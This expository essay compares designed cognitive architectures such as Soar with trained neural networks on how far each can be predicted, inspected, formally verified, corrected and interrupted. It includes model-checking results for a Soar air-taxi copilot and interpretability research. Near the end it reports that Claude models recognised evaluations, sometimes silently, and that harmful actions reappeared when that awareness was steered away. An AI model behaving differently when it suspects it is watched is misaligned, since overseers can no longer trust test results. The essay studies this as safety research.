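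*Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) sets out what air traffic controllers would need from an AI assistant, and distinguishes two properties that help people inspect such a system. A system is *legible* if people can easily read what it has learned, for example as rules. It is *traceable* if they can follow how it reached a decision at some useful level, even if the smaller steps are opaque. A planner that chose between labelled tasks, such as "delay this aircraft" and "change its route", would be traceable even if a trained network carried out each task.

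Either kind of system can be too large to understand in practice. Bieger and Thórisson rate NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning system, as understandable in principle, but warn that its reasoning traces may grow too large for people to take in. They judge that deep networks fail nearly all their requirements, whereas NARS meets them or could with some adaptation. They rated the designs without running the systems, so the ratings are informed opinions, not measurements.

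Engineers can test whether people have interpreted an internal state correctly by asking them what it means, changing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes as they expected. If a robot's working memory contains "a person is near", deleting that fact should allow the robot to go fast. If deleting it makes no difference, the label is misleading or some other part of the system is controlling the speed. Designed systems need this test too, because their labels are only names that a programmer chose.

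### Proving something and fixing something

A proof needs a precise property and a model of the system and its surroundings. For a simple version of the delivery robot, an engineer might prove that it never selects the fast option when "a person is near" is in working memory. The proof would still hold if the camera missed someone and the robot ran into them. Evidence of safety therefore needs to include both a proof that others can check and tests showing that the model matches the real robot and corridor.

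A system can be verifiable without being inspectable. For example, a small trained network might use 20 on-off signals to control whether a door opens. It has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs, so a computer could try them all and verify that the door never opens during a fire alarm, even if nobody knew what the network's parameters meant.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes this method of checking every possible input for any network with a fixed input size, and acknowledges that it soon becomes impractical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible versions. Engineers would have to prove properties of whole groups of inputs at once instead of checking each input.

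An engineer who can find a fault may not be able to fix it safely. TacAir-Soar has over 8,000 rules, which makes about 32 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but an engineer who changes a rule has to find the ones that do. Two rules were enough to cause this problem in the delivery robot, where replacing "reject" with "prohibit" removed one danger but left the robot stuck.

Air traffic control is a good test of whether a system can be corrected, because directives can change from day to day. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, Bieger and Thórisson would like controllers to be able to tell the system the new figure and have it adapt almost at once. Having to retrain the part that handles distances would be less good, and having to retrain the whole system would be poor. They also want users to be able to switch off individual tasks that the system has learned. In each case,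 engineers should test the change on situations beyond the one that revealed the fault, because fixing the known example may have broken something else.

Correcting a system doesn't always require understanding it. If last week's version worked, an engineer can restore it without knowing what went wrong. But being able to correct a system later doesn't help during an accident. A robot that has lost its radio connection in the basement may be easy to repair in the evening, but nobody can stop it until somebody reaches it.

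### Stopping a system in time

People can interrupt an AI system that nobody fully understands. For example, an operator can stop a language model on a company's server between any two words, even though nobody can fully explain why it chose those words.

People also have to be able to stop the system in time. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, mentions a trading program at the Knight Capital Group that lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. An off switch does little to limit such a loss if people need half an hour to realize they should use it.

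A system can also cause harm by the way it stops. Fox's other example is a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, which dragged an injured pedestrian six metres while pulling over, normally the safe thing for a car to do. To test interruption properly, engineers have to stop the system at awkward moments as well as quiet ones, and record how long it takes to stop and what state it ends up in. ISO/IEC's specification also treats the handover as a source of cost and uncertainty, both for the machine and for the person taking over.

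People can read everything in a Soar agent's rules and working memory, but this does not mean they can stop it. Without access to the console, they can stop the agent only if it has a rule for responding to "stop". Laird describes Soar agents as "completely autonomous, without direct human control" in his list of capabilities that a humanlike agent should have, and he counts this autonomy as one of Soar's strengths.

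### Why no checker works on every program

Some researchers argue that nobody could verify or predict an advanced AI, however its developers built it. Their main mathematical tool is *Rice's theorem* (1953), which concerns properties of the outputs programs give for their inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

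The proof depends on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Melo and colleagues explain the basic idea by imagining a program that contains a supposed checker, runs the checker on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Now suppose that someone has a safety checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send the command "full speed". Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program W:

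1. Run P on x, without sending any commands.
2. If P stops, send "full speed".

W sends the command only if P stops, so running the safety checker on W would reveal whether P stops. No program can determine that for every P, so the safety checker cannot exist.

The same construction works for any other property the theorem covers. Step 2 can be any unsafe behaviour if a program that does nothing counts as safe, or any safe behaviour if such a program counts as unsafe.

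The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly never send "full speed". Engineers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse to run any program it cannot prove safe. They will reject some safe programs, which may be acceptable.

Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building systems from parts that have been proved safe, and combining them only in ways that keep the proof valid. In one of their designs, a "judge" program checks each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish running, every output that gets through satisfies the judge. The design works equally well for a trained network and a hand-written program. However, the judge is difficult to write. If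 it considers one action at a time, it might approve ten parcel deliveries that together block a fire exit.

Rice's theorem also does not cover facts about the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can always determine. Similarly, a checker can confirm that a program contains a particular stop routine, but it cannot always tell whether that routine will run. Fox, replying to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that the theorem does not in general settle whether anyone can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

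None of this favours designed architectures over trained networks, since both are programs. If anything, a network by itself is easier to check, because one pass through it is a fixed amount of arithmetic that always ends. A Soar agent can go on making decisions indefinitely, and so can a language model that a harness runs in a loop with no step limit. An exhaustive check is always possible in theory, because a real computer has finite memory, but it is impractical because even a million bits have 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

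Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Even after someone has proved such a system safe, no general method can determine in advance whether it will still be safe after its next change. This applies to a Soar agent that learns new rules, a MeTTa program that rewrites itself and a network that continues to train. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an AGI cannot be both truly general and certifiably safe over time.

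The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because it is again about a method that would work for every system and every change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. People could try to repeat that verification before allowing each change, and they could also accept only changes that come with a proof. The paper counts such restrictions as sacrifices, but a hospital might be content with a robot that improves more slowly.

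Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising an AI with a second one would not help, because any adequate supervisor would be an AGI and need supervising too. This argument is doubtful when the supervised system can supply proofs, because a simple program can check a proof it could never have found.

### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy offers a separate proof that nobody can predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict them all accurately could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the same proof in a wider argument about control.

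The proof shows less than it seems to, because some decisions are easy to predict. Even a beginner can guess that a grandmaster who can give checkmate will do so. A person can also predict a program's decision, without becoming any smarter, by running a copy of it on the same input. Soar's *decide* command gives this sort of prediction one step ahead. A copy is less useful for predicting next week's decisions, because they depend on events that haven't happened yet.

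Yampolskiy grants that people may still be able to predict overall outcomes and make useful statistical forecasts, but he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This would follow only if safety required knowing every step. If a hospital's robot has no arms and no way of unlocking the drugs cupboard, the hospital doesn't need to know the robot's route to be sure it won't open the cupboard.

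Yudkowsky makes the argument more carefully. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly could play as well as Deep Blue, so its programmers had to give up that ability to make it play better than they did. But their uncertainty was of an unusual kind, which Arbital illustrates with an imaginary program named RandomBlue.

Suppose a weak chess player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second opponent, RandomBlue, chooses each of its moves at random using the player's probabilities. The player is equally unsure of both opponents' next moves, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably takes advantage of something the player missed.

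This predictability is reassuring only if the agent is pursuing a goal people want. A very capable agent with the wrong goal would be just as likely to achieve it, so people need to know what the agent's goals are and whether they will stay the same.

An agent is also easier to control if it has few ways to act. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. People can be much less sure of the limits of an agent that can write programs and use the internet.

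Again, the argument applies to both approaches. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, were in the same position as Deep Blue's. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who approves the design of a smarter agent must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. They have to rely on whatever else they can establish about the agent, and the questions they need to ask depend on how its developers built it.

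| Property | Question for a designed architecture | Question for a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Can people still foretell what the agent will do after it has learned most of its knowledge for itself? | Do tests on some tasks, in one harness, show what the model will do on other tasks or in another harness? |
| Inspectable | Do the symbols still mean what their labels suggest, and can anyone follow millions of them? | Can researchers work out what the numbers represent, and show that they are right? |
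| Verifiable | Does a proof about the rules also cover errors in perception and rules the agent learns later? | Can anyone prove a useful property of a network this large, over all the inputs it might receive? |
| Correctable | Can engineers change one rule without upsetting its interactions with thousands of others? | Can further training remove a fault without merely hiding it or creating another? |
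| Interruptible | Will the agent stop when someone tells it to, whatever rules it has learned? | Can the surrounding software stop the model in time, along with anything the model has started? |

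## Whether an explicit architecture can be inspected and verified

A common argument for cognitive architectures starts from their parts. A trained network is a mass of numbers, whereas a designed mind has distinct modules with clear interfaces, so engineers should be able to inspect and verify each module separately. They could then establish how the agent will behave before anyone relies on it. The argument has four premises:

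1. People have specified each part separately.
2. Each part does what its label suggests.
3. Guarantees about the parts combine into a guarantee about the whole.
4. The agent stays as it was when people checked it.

If any of these is false, the engineers may have perfectly good proofs about something other than the agent they are about to use.

The parts of Soar's architecture, such as its memories and selection procedure, have specified functions. According to Laird, every Soar agent uses the same architecture, and people who build agents never edit its C and C++ code, so a fact about the selection procedure is true of all Soar agents. But most of what an agent does comes from its rules, which do not have clear interfaces. A rule can respond to almost anything in working memory, and whatever it adds there can trigger other rules. Soar therefore comes with a specification of how to select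 an operator, but someone has to write a separate specification of what each agent should do, such as how an agent that drives should brake or respond to pedestrians.

### Turning rules into something a computer can check

Perhaps the best test of the argument comes from aviation. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a copilot in Soar for an air taxi, a small aircraft for short trips over a city. The copilot flew only in a simulator, and the human pilot made all the final decisions.

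The team concentrated on two emergencies. In one, tall buildings interfere with the GPS. The copilot compares the GPS position with positions from a laser scanner (lidar) and an inertial unit, which calculates position from the aircraft's movements. It then warns the pilot, who can agree or disagree that the GPS is unreliable. In the other emergency, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot calls off the landing and the copilot suggests other places to land.

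The team checked the copilot by *model checking*, an automatic search through the states of a formal model for any that break a stated property. Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. There are only four combinations of these beliefs, so a checker can try them all. If the programmer has mistakenly given path-following priority over stopping, the robot behaves well in three cases but keeps going when there is an obstacle on the path. Dennis writes that the method typically finds mistakes like this one, where a programmer has not thought about several things happening at once.

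The team's checker, nuXmv, cannot read Soar rules, so they wrote a program to translate them. One of the copilot's rules means roughly:

If the task is takeoff, the aircraft is in vertical flight and the throttle is below 0.9, then propose the operator "takeoff".

The translator collects the variables from all the rules, replaces Soar's abbreviations with full names, and turns each rule into a *transition*, which specifies when a variable changes and what it changes to. With shorter names, this rule becomes:

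```
next(operator) = case
    phase = run & task = takeoff & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
    TRUE : operator;
esac;
```

The checker uses the first line whose conditions hold. If the throttle is at 0.6 and the other conditions hold, the next operator is "takeoff". If the throttle is at exactly 0.9, the first line does not apply, and the second leaves the operator unchanged. The checker can follow the transitions from every permitted starting point to determine whether any sequence of events leads to a state the engineers have forbidden.

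The translation loses part of Soar's method for choosing operators. The Soar rule only proposes an operator, and the eight-step procedure described earlier then chooses among the proposals. The transition in the translated model sets the operator directly, and if several lines apply, their order determines which operator is chosen. The translator puts operators that have priority at the top of the list and all the others at the bottom, so the model has two levels of preference where Soar has many. For the delivery robot, the choice between "reject" and "prohibit" determined whether it sped past a person or got stuck, and a model with only two levels could not represent that difference. The model also can't represent ties, because it takes the operator higher on the list where Soar would reach an impasse.

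This may not have mattered much for the copilot, which mostly follows set procedures, but it would matter for an agent that often has to weigh options. Bhattacharyya acknowledges in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* that researchers still have to deal with "fundamental differences" between cognitive and formal representations.

### What the checks found

The team ran 24 queries on the sensor emergency and 26 on the aborted landing. Some tested whether the agent could ever reach a particular state, others whether a limit always held (that the throttle never exceeds 1.0, for example) or how the agent responded to a fault. The shortest took 6 steps and the longest 140. Between them, the model checking, the simulations and the work of writing the requirements down formally revealed nine errors:

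| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Copilot's design | It had no rule for the pilot agreeing or disagreeing, because other software handled the answer |
| Copilot's design | Its rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle could go past its maximum |
| Copilot's design | It ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
| Copilot's design | It never cleared the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it |
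| Copilot's design | It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable |
| Translation | The model included a feature of Soar that it did not need |
| Translation | The model treated some variables as whole numbers although they held fractions |
| Copilot's requirements | Misplaced brackets affected which sensor the copilot should recommend |
| Pilot's requirements | The pilot's choice of landing site came one time step too late |

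Five of the nine errors were in the copilot itself, so the work was worthwhile. The missing 0.9 is the kind of thing people overlook when they read rules one at a time. But the team used several methods together and did not compare them with ordinary testing alone, so it is hard to know how many of these errors good tests would have caught.

The translation errors are more troubling because they affect the checking itself. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable holds a whole number, a fraction or a word, but nuXmv does. At one point the model had the wrong declaration for the air brake, so every property that should have failed passed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not explain why, but the mistake probably left the model with no possible next step. A property of this kind is a claim about every run of the model, so it is automatically true if there are no runs.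 The team could notice the problem because they knew that some of the properties should fail, but if they had tested only properties that should hold, all the results would have looked correct.

Even a valid proof may cover a slightly different property from the one people care about. One requirement was that the copilot should keep using the same sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available. This was awkward to express in nuXmv, so the team instead verified that the copilot selects no replacement until a sensor has gone wrong and the pilot has agreed. That property applies only until the pilot first agrees, so it would allow the copilot to switch sensors without permission later in the flight. It also doesn't require the replacement to be reliable. The copilot was failing to check this, a fault the team discovered while matching the two sets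 of requirements. They acknowledge that the properties don't match perfectly.

The checks also relied on a description of the aircraft and its sensors, such as how the throttle affects altitude. Without this description, the checker produced a case in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, only because the physics was missing. It also produced a case in which a sensor failed and then recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault, which could easily happen to a GPS receiver among tall buildings. Engineers who add a description to rule out absurd cases have to be careful not to rule out realistic ones as well.

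### What "reliable" means

A model checker cannot detect a misleading label. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a procedure UNDERSTAND, which soon leads everyone, including the programmer, to believe that it understands something. He advised calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. He also thought the name of Soar's ancestor, the General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

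The copilot has a label of this sort. It classifies a sensor as "reliable" if the position it reports is close enough to that reported by at least one other sensor, so the label means "agrees with another sensor". Suppose, in an invented example, that the permitted difference is 10 metres and the lidar is correct, but the GPS and the inertial unit both place the aircraft 50 metres too far east, perhaps because the inertial unit uses the GPS to correct itself. The copilot will classify the two wrong sensors as reliable and the lidar as unreliable.

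The label also makes some of the proofs look more impressive than they are. The team proved nine properties of the pilot and copilot working together. Three of these were that the GPS, the lidar and the inertial unit can each never be the only reliable sensor. This would be surprising if it were about real reliability, since two of an aircraft's three sensors can fail. After McDermott's substitution, the claim is only that no sensor can be the only one that agrees with another, which is obvious because if one sensor agrees with a second, the second also agrees with the first.

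The copilot's design is still reasonable, because comparing sensors is a normal way to find a faulty one and the aircraft has nothing else to check them against. The explicit design also helps, because the definition of "reliable" is a short formula, and a critic can find its weakness by reading it. If a trained network had learned something like reliability, researchers would first have to find it among the parameters. But people get this benefit only if they read the definitions, not just the labels, and a generally intelligent agent would have an enormous number of definitions, many of which it would have created itself.

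### From the parts to the whole

Parts that work correctly individually can still go wrong together. The copilot's rules sent commands to a separate Java program, and each command took a moment to have an effect. Until it did, the conditions for sending it still held, so the copilot repeated the operation. The team solved this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

A more general remedy is to write down what each part assumes about the others. If one part guarantees what another assumes, a tool can combine their guarantees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied this method to the whole team, modelling the pilot as a component that always answers warnings. They used it to prove the nine properties, including that the copilot does not change sensors if the pilot disagrees.

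All nine are conditional on the copilot and the pilot each meeting their requirements. Designers can enforce some of the pilot's requirements through the controls, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft is not landing, but they cannot make a pilot respond to a warning.

Four years later, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, examined what happens when the pilot stays silent. They tested a property that allows an unreliable sensor to remain in use only in three circumstances: the pilot has disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable sensor available one step earlier. The tool found a way to break it in two steps:

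| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Copilot's assessment of it | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Size of the error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Was the sensor reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
| Was a reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |

At step 0 the sensor has just become unreliable, so the property holds. At step 1 none of the three exceptions applies, and the aircraft is still using an unreliable sensor although a better one is available.

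As a partial remedy, the new copilot can switch to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This shortens the problem, but the bad sensor stays in use while the copilot waits. Switching without an answer also conflicts with the 2021 requirement that the sensor should change only if the pilot agrees. A model checker can reveal such a conflict, but designers have to decide whether the copilot should always wait for permission or act when nobody answers.

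Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover whose engineers want to show that it will go to its charger when it needs to. The rover has one agent that sets goals, another that carries out plans, and a separate route planner. The proof combines several smaller results:

- If the battery is low and the charger is not the current goal, the plan agent sends a recharge message.
- If the goal agent believes that the rover needs to recharge, it makes the charger the target.
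- Every route that the planner suggests includes the target.
- If the plan agent has a route to the charger, it tells the control system to follow it.

This chain of guarantees is incomplete. The message also has to arrive. The planner has to suggest at least one route, because "every route includes the target" is also true when there are no routes. The battery monitor has to be accurate, and the battery has to last the journey. Engineers can state each of these as a further property and then prove or test it. Guarantees about parts therefore combine only to the extent that someone has identified everything that has to happen between the parts.

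### The problem of scale

The copilot and the rover are small systems. TacAir-Soar has 8,000 rules, which form about 85 billion groups of three in addition to the 32 million pairs mentioned earlier. A model checker searches states rather than combinations of rules, but the number of states can grow even faster. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 4 facts give 16 states and 40 give about a trillion.

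Dennis gives verification figures for a cruise control program that is not written in Soar but also has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Its decisions depend on four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. When any combination of these facts could occur at any time, the checker needed 4,906 states and just over 32 minutes to prove one property. The researchers then assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, which cut the work to 1,677 states and a little over 8 minutes.

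Real drivers do accelerate when it is unsafe, so a proof that assumes they don't can miss a fault. The researchers demonstrated this by removing the program's ability to override a driver who accelerated dangerously. The faulty program still passed the check because the assumption excluded the only situations in which the fault mattered. They then ran it in a motorway simulation with a monitor that watched for violations of the assumptions, and the monitor detected the driver's unsafe acceleration and issued a warning. This is a sensible way to find out that a proof no longer applies, although at motorway speed the warning may come too late to help.

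Researchers have also checked models written in ACT-R. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* describes a 2019 study in which Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski translated ACT-R models into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A checker could then look for deadlocks, badly written rules and tasks that would take too long. In 2017 Gall and Frühwirth developed a test of whether an ACT-R model reaches the same result whatever order its rules fire in. Both methods help psychologists establish that a program expresses their theory of how people think, but an agent that acts in the world also needs proofs about its surroundings.

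The Common Model paper tries to find one method that would work for both architectures. It uses three toy models: an agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, one that remembers which person was in which place, and one that measures out water with two jugs. The researchers translated these for nuXmv by hand, which they found tedious and error-prone, and did not run any automated verification. They also left out chunking and the random element in ACT-R's memory retrieval. They plan to write a compiler to do the translation. The copilot team already had an automatic translator for Soar in 2021, so the paper does not show the most that can be verified, but its toy models are much smaller than TacAir-Soar.

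Engineers can avoid much of the search by choosing properties that depend on very few rules. In Soar, for example, a prohibition holds even if another rule requires the same operator. Suppose one of the delivery robot's rules prohibits going fast whenever "a person is near" is in the topstate. Engineers need to study only this rule and the selection procedure to establish that the robot will not select that operator while the rule applies, even if the robot has 7,999 other rules.

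Other rules could still bypass the prohibition. They might propose a differently named operator that also makes the robot go fast, send a command straight to the motors from a substate, or delete the record that a person is near. A small program between Soar and the motors could block high speeds more simply, but it would work just as well for a robot controlled by a trained network.

### After the agent has learned

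The 2025 copilot learns when its pilot wants a warning. It never warns about normal differences between the sensors and always warns about dangerous ones. For the two levels in between, it learns whether to warn through the reinforcement learning described earlier, with a reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a penalty when the pilot rejects it. The architecture-level model includes the exchange of warnings and answers but not how an answer changes the chance of later warnings, so proofs about the model do not cover what the copilot learns.

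However, Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the project added a function for learning the pilot's preferred warning threshold and then proved all of the resulting system's requirements. Engineers can prove a property without knowing which threshold the copilot will learn if the property holds for every threshold it could learn. Designers can make such proofs easier by fixing what happens at the extremes and leaving only the middle to learning, as the 2025 design does.

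Such a proof would not show that the learned warnings are good, and there is little evidence on whether they are. A script played the part of the pilot. Ganeriwala and colleagues list a preference for no warnings about the inertial unit at either middle level, but they also report a learned score of 0.95 in favour of warning at low levels of error. For the lidar, the listed preference is to warn, but the score for warning at low levels is −1. These figures may come from different runs. However, the copilot shows the pilot its labelled scores, so a pilot can notice when one looks wrong, which nobody could do by looking at the parameters of a large network.

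Chunking changes an agent more deeply because it adds rules. Soar's website lists a 2022 dissertation by Mazin Assanie, *Learning General and Correct Procedural Knowledge in a Cognitive Architecture*. "Correct" has a narrow meaning here. Soar's manual calls a learned rule correct if it produces exactly the results that the original reasoning would have produced. If someone disabled the rule, the agent would go back into a substate, reason as it did before and reach the same answer. A rule can therefore be correct in this sense and still give a wrong answer, if the original reasoning did.

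Soar does not guarantee even faithfulness in every case. Its developers have built filters that reject rules affected by some, but not all, of the known causes of error. The filter for reasoning that depends on something being absent from the substate is off by default because it would prevent all learning in some agents.

Other errors appear only later. Suppose the delivery robot works out from a stored map that the east corridor is the quickest way to the laboratory, and learns a rule for choosing it. The hospital then closes the corridor and somebody updates the map. If the rule's conditions do not include the map, the robot will keep choosing the closed corridor, even though reasoning from the updated map would send it another way.

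These details determine which proofs remain valid after learning. A faithful rule leads to the same choice as before, so a proof about which route the robot chooses may still hold. But the rule skips the steps that used to lead to that choice. If engineers had proved that the robot always consults its map before choosing a corridor, that proof no longer applies once a rule makes the map unnecessary. The robot also acts at once where it used to deliberate, so it may encounter different conditions in the corridor than it would have after deliberating.

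Engineers can check an agent again after it has learned. In *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) translate learned Soar rules into timed automata for the Uppaal checker and prove the translation correct. Their example is a drone that loses its radio link over a city and must choose among four emergency procedures. The method works whether the agent learned its rules by chunking or in some other way. This is the best answer so far to the objection that proofs about an agent may no longer hold once it learns.

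The check still has to finish before a bad rule can do harm. Soar adds a chunk to its procedural memory as soon as the chunk is built, and the chunk can immediately fire on anything else in working memory that matches. Even the small cruise control program took half an hour to check under the weakest assumptions. In that time, a Soar agent deciding every 50 milliseconds would make nearly 39,000 decisions.

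The simplest solution is to let the agent learn in a simulator, switch chunking off, verify the agent and only then deploy it. Soar would still create temporary rules, known as justifications, when a substate returned a result. According to the manual, these can also be too general, so the verification would have to allow for them. Engineers could repeat the process every month with whatever the agent had experienced in the meantime. Companies do much the same with language models, whose parameters normally stay fixed after training. Alternatively, engineers could change Soar so that it held back each new rule until it had passed a check. Either way, the agent could not use a new rule straight away, which is a drawback for a system that is supposed to cope with situations nobody foresaw.

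The prohibition on going fast near people needs less rechecking. Chunking only adds rules, and no added rule can overrule a prohibition, so the prohibition stays in force as the agent learns. Engineers would still have to keep checking whether the agent had learned a way to get around it.

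## Whether a trained network can be understood and corrected

A trained network has no equivalent of a Soar prohibition, which an engineer can read and no later rule can overrule. Critics argue that people cannot read the procedures inside a network, because nobody wrote them, and therefore cannot control them.

The starting point is correct, because training, not a designer, sets a network's parameters. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the inside of language models, opens by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers may still be able to find out, just as surgeons understand the human heart well enough to repair it although nobody designed it.

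### Features and circuits

As text passes through a network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Anyone who has the model can record them all, but interpreting them is much harder. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, and for *circuits*, the connections through which some features strengthen or weaken others. In an image network, for example, features for wheels and windows might feed into one for cars.

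This would be easiest if each neuron (a single unit in a layer) stood for one thing. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated jobs, including a famous one that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three concepts:

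| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If both neurons are at 0.7, the picture may show a boat, or it may show a faint cat and a faint car. To untangle such cases, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the features used

where λ sets how strongly it favours short explanations. Both readings reproduce the activations exactly. The boat has a total strength of 1, while the cat and the car add up to 1.4, so the autoencoder reports a boat. This is usually a sensible guess, because most pictures contain very few of the things a network can recognise, but it will be wrong about a picture that really does contain a faint cat and a faint car.

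Some researchers think neural networks were never as hard to interpret as they seemed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames weak tools and flaws in InceptionV1, the old image network that supplied much of the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later design improvements, with no change in size or training data. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model in which about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

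Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the audits behind it are preliminary. In a network with a million neurons, 3% would still be 30,000. Labelling every neuron would not show how the neurons act together, just as reading TacAir-Soar's rules one by one would not show how the rules interact. Progress on circuits has been slower. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, a forum summary of recent papers, reports that researchers had reproduced "attribution graphs", which trace the features that led to a particular answer, on several models. The graphs could explain the answers to only a minority of prompts.

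Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis reported activity related to emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and so have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. At a minimum, a method that finds a "deception feature" in a trained model should fail to find one in a random network.

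A more demanding test is to change the supposed feature and see whether the behaviour changes as expected, as with the facts in a robot's working memory. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took no harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit one, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented this suspicion. One was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions while it ran.

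The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions harmful actions returned in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings gave 5% or less. Steering in random directions had neither effect, which is good evidence that the chosen directions represented roughly what the researchers thought. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even when steered, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which took harmful actions in about 11% of cases. Still, the unsteered model's score of zero depended partly on recognising the test, and its answers alone would not have shown how much.

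### Turning activations into text

Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features that somebody still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have a model write the interpretation. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation and writes a short description in English. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for reducing

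loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction.

The researchers measure the share of the variation between activations that the descriptions preserve, which is one minus the loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor achieves 0.15, the share is 0.70. After a warm-up on ordinary summaries of text, the share was between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still lost at least a fifth of the variation.

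One test used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the next, the description already mentioned "rabbit", apparently as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

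The tool has also helped developers repair a model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This clue was at least as good as any that inspecting a Soar model's working memory would have given, and it led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

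Descriptions can also reveal that a model is aware of being tested when it does not say so. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the tool indicated such awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, and that the model had never mentioned it on 7 of those 10. The tool also gave a positive reading in about 4% of ordinary conversations, so a result just over 5% is hardly different from noise.

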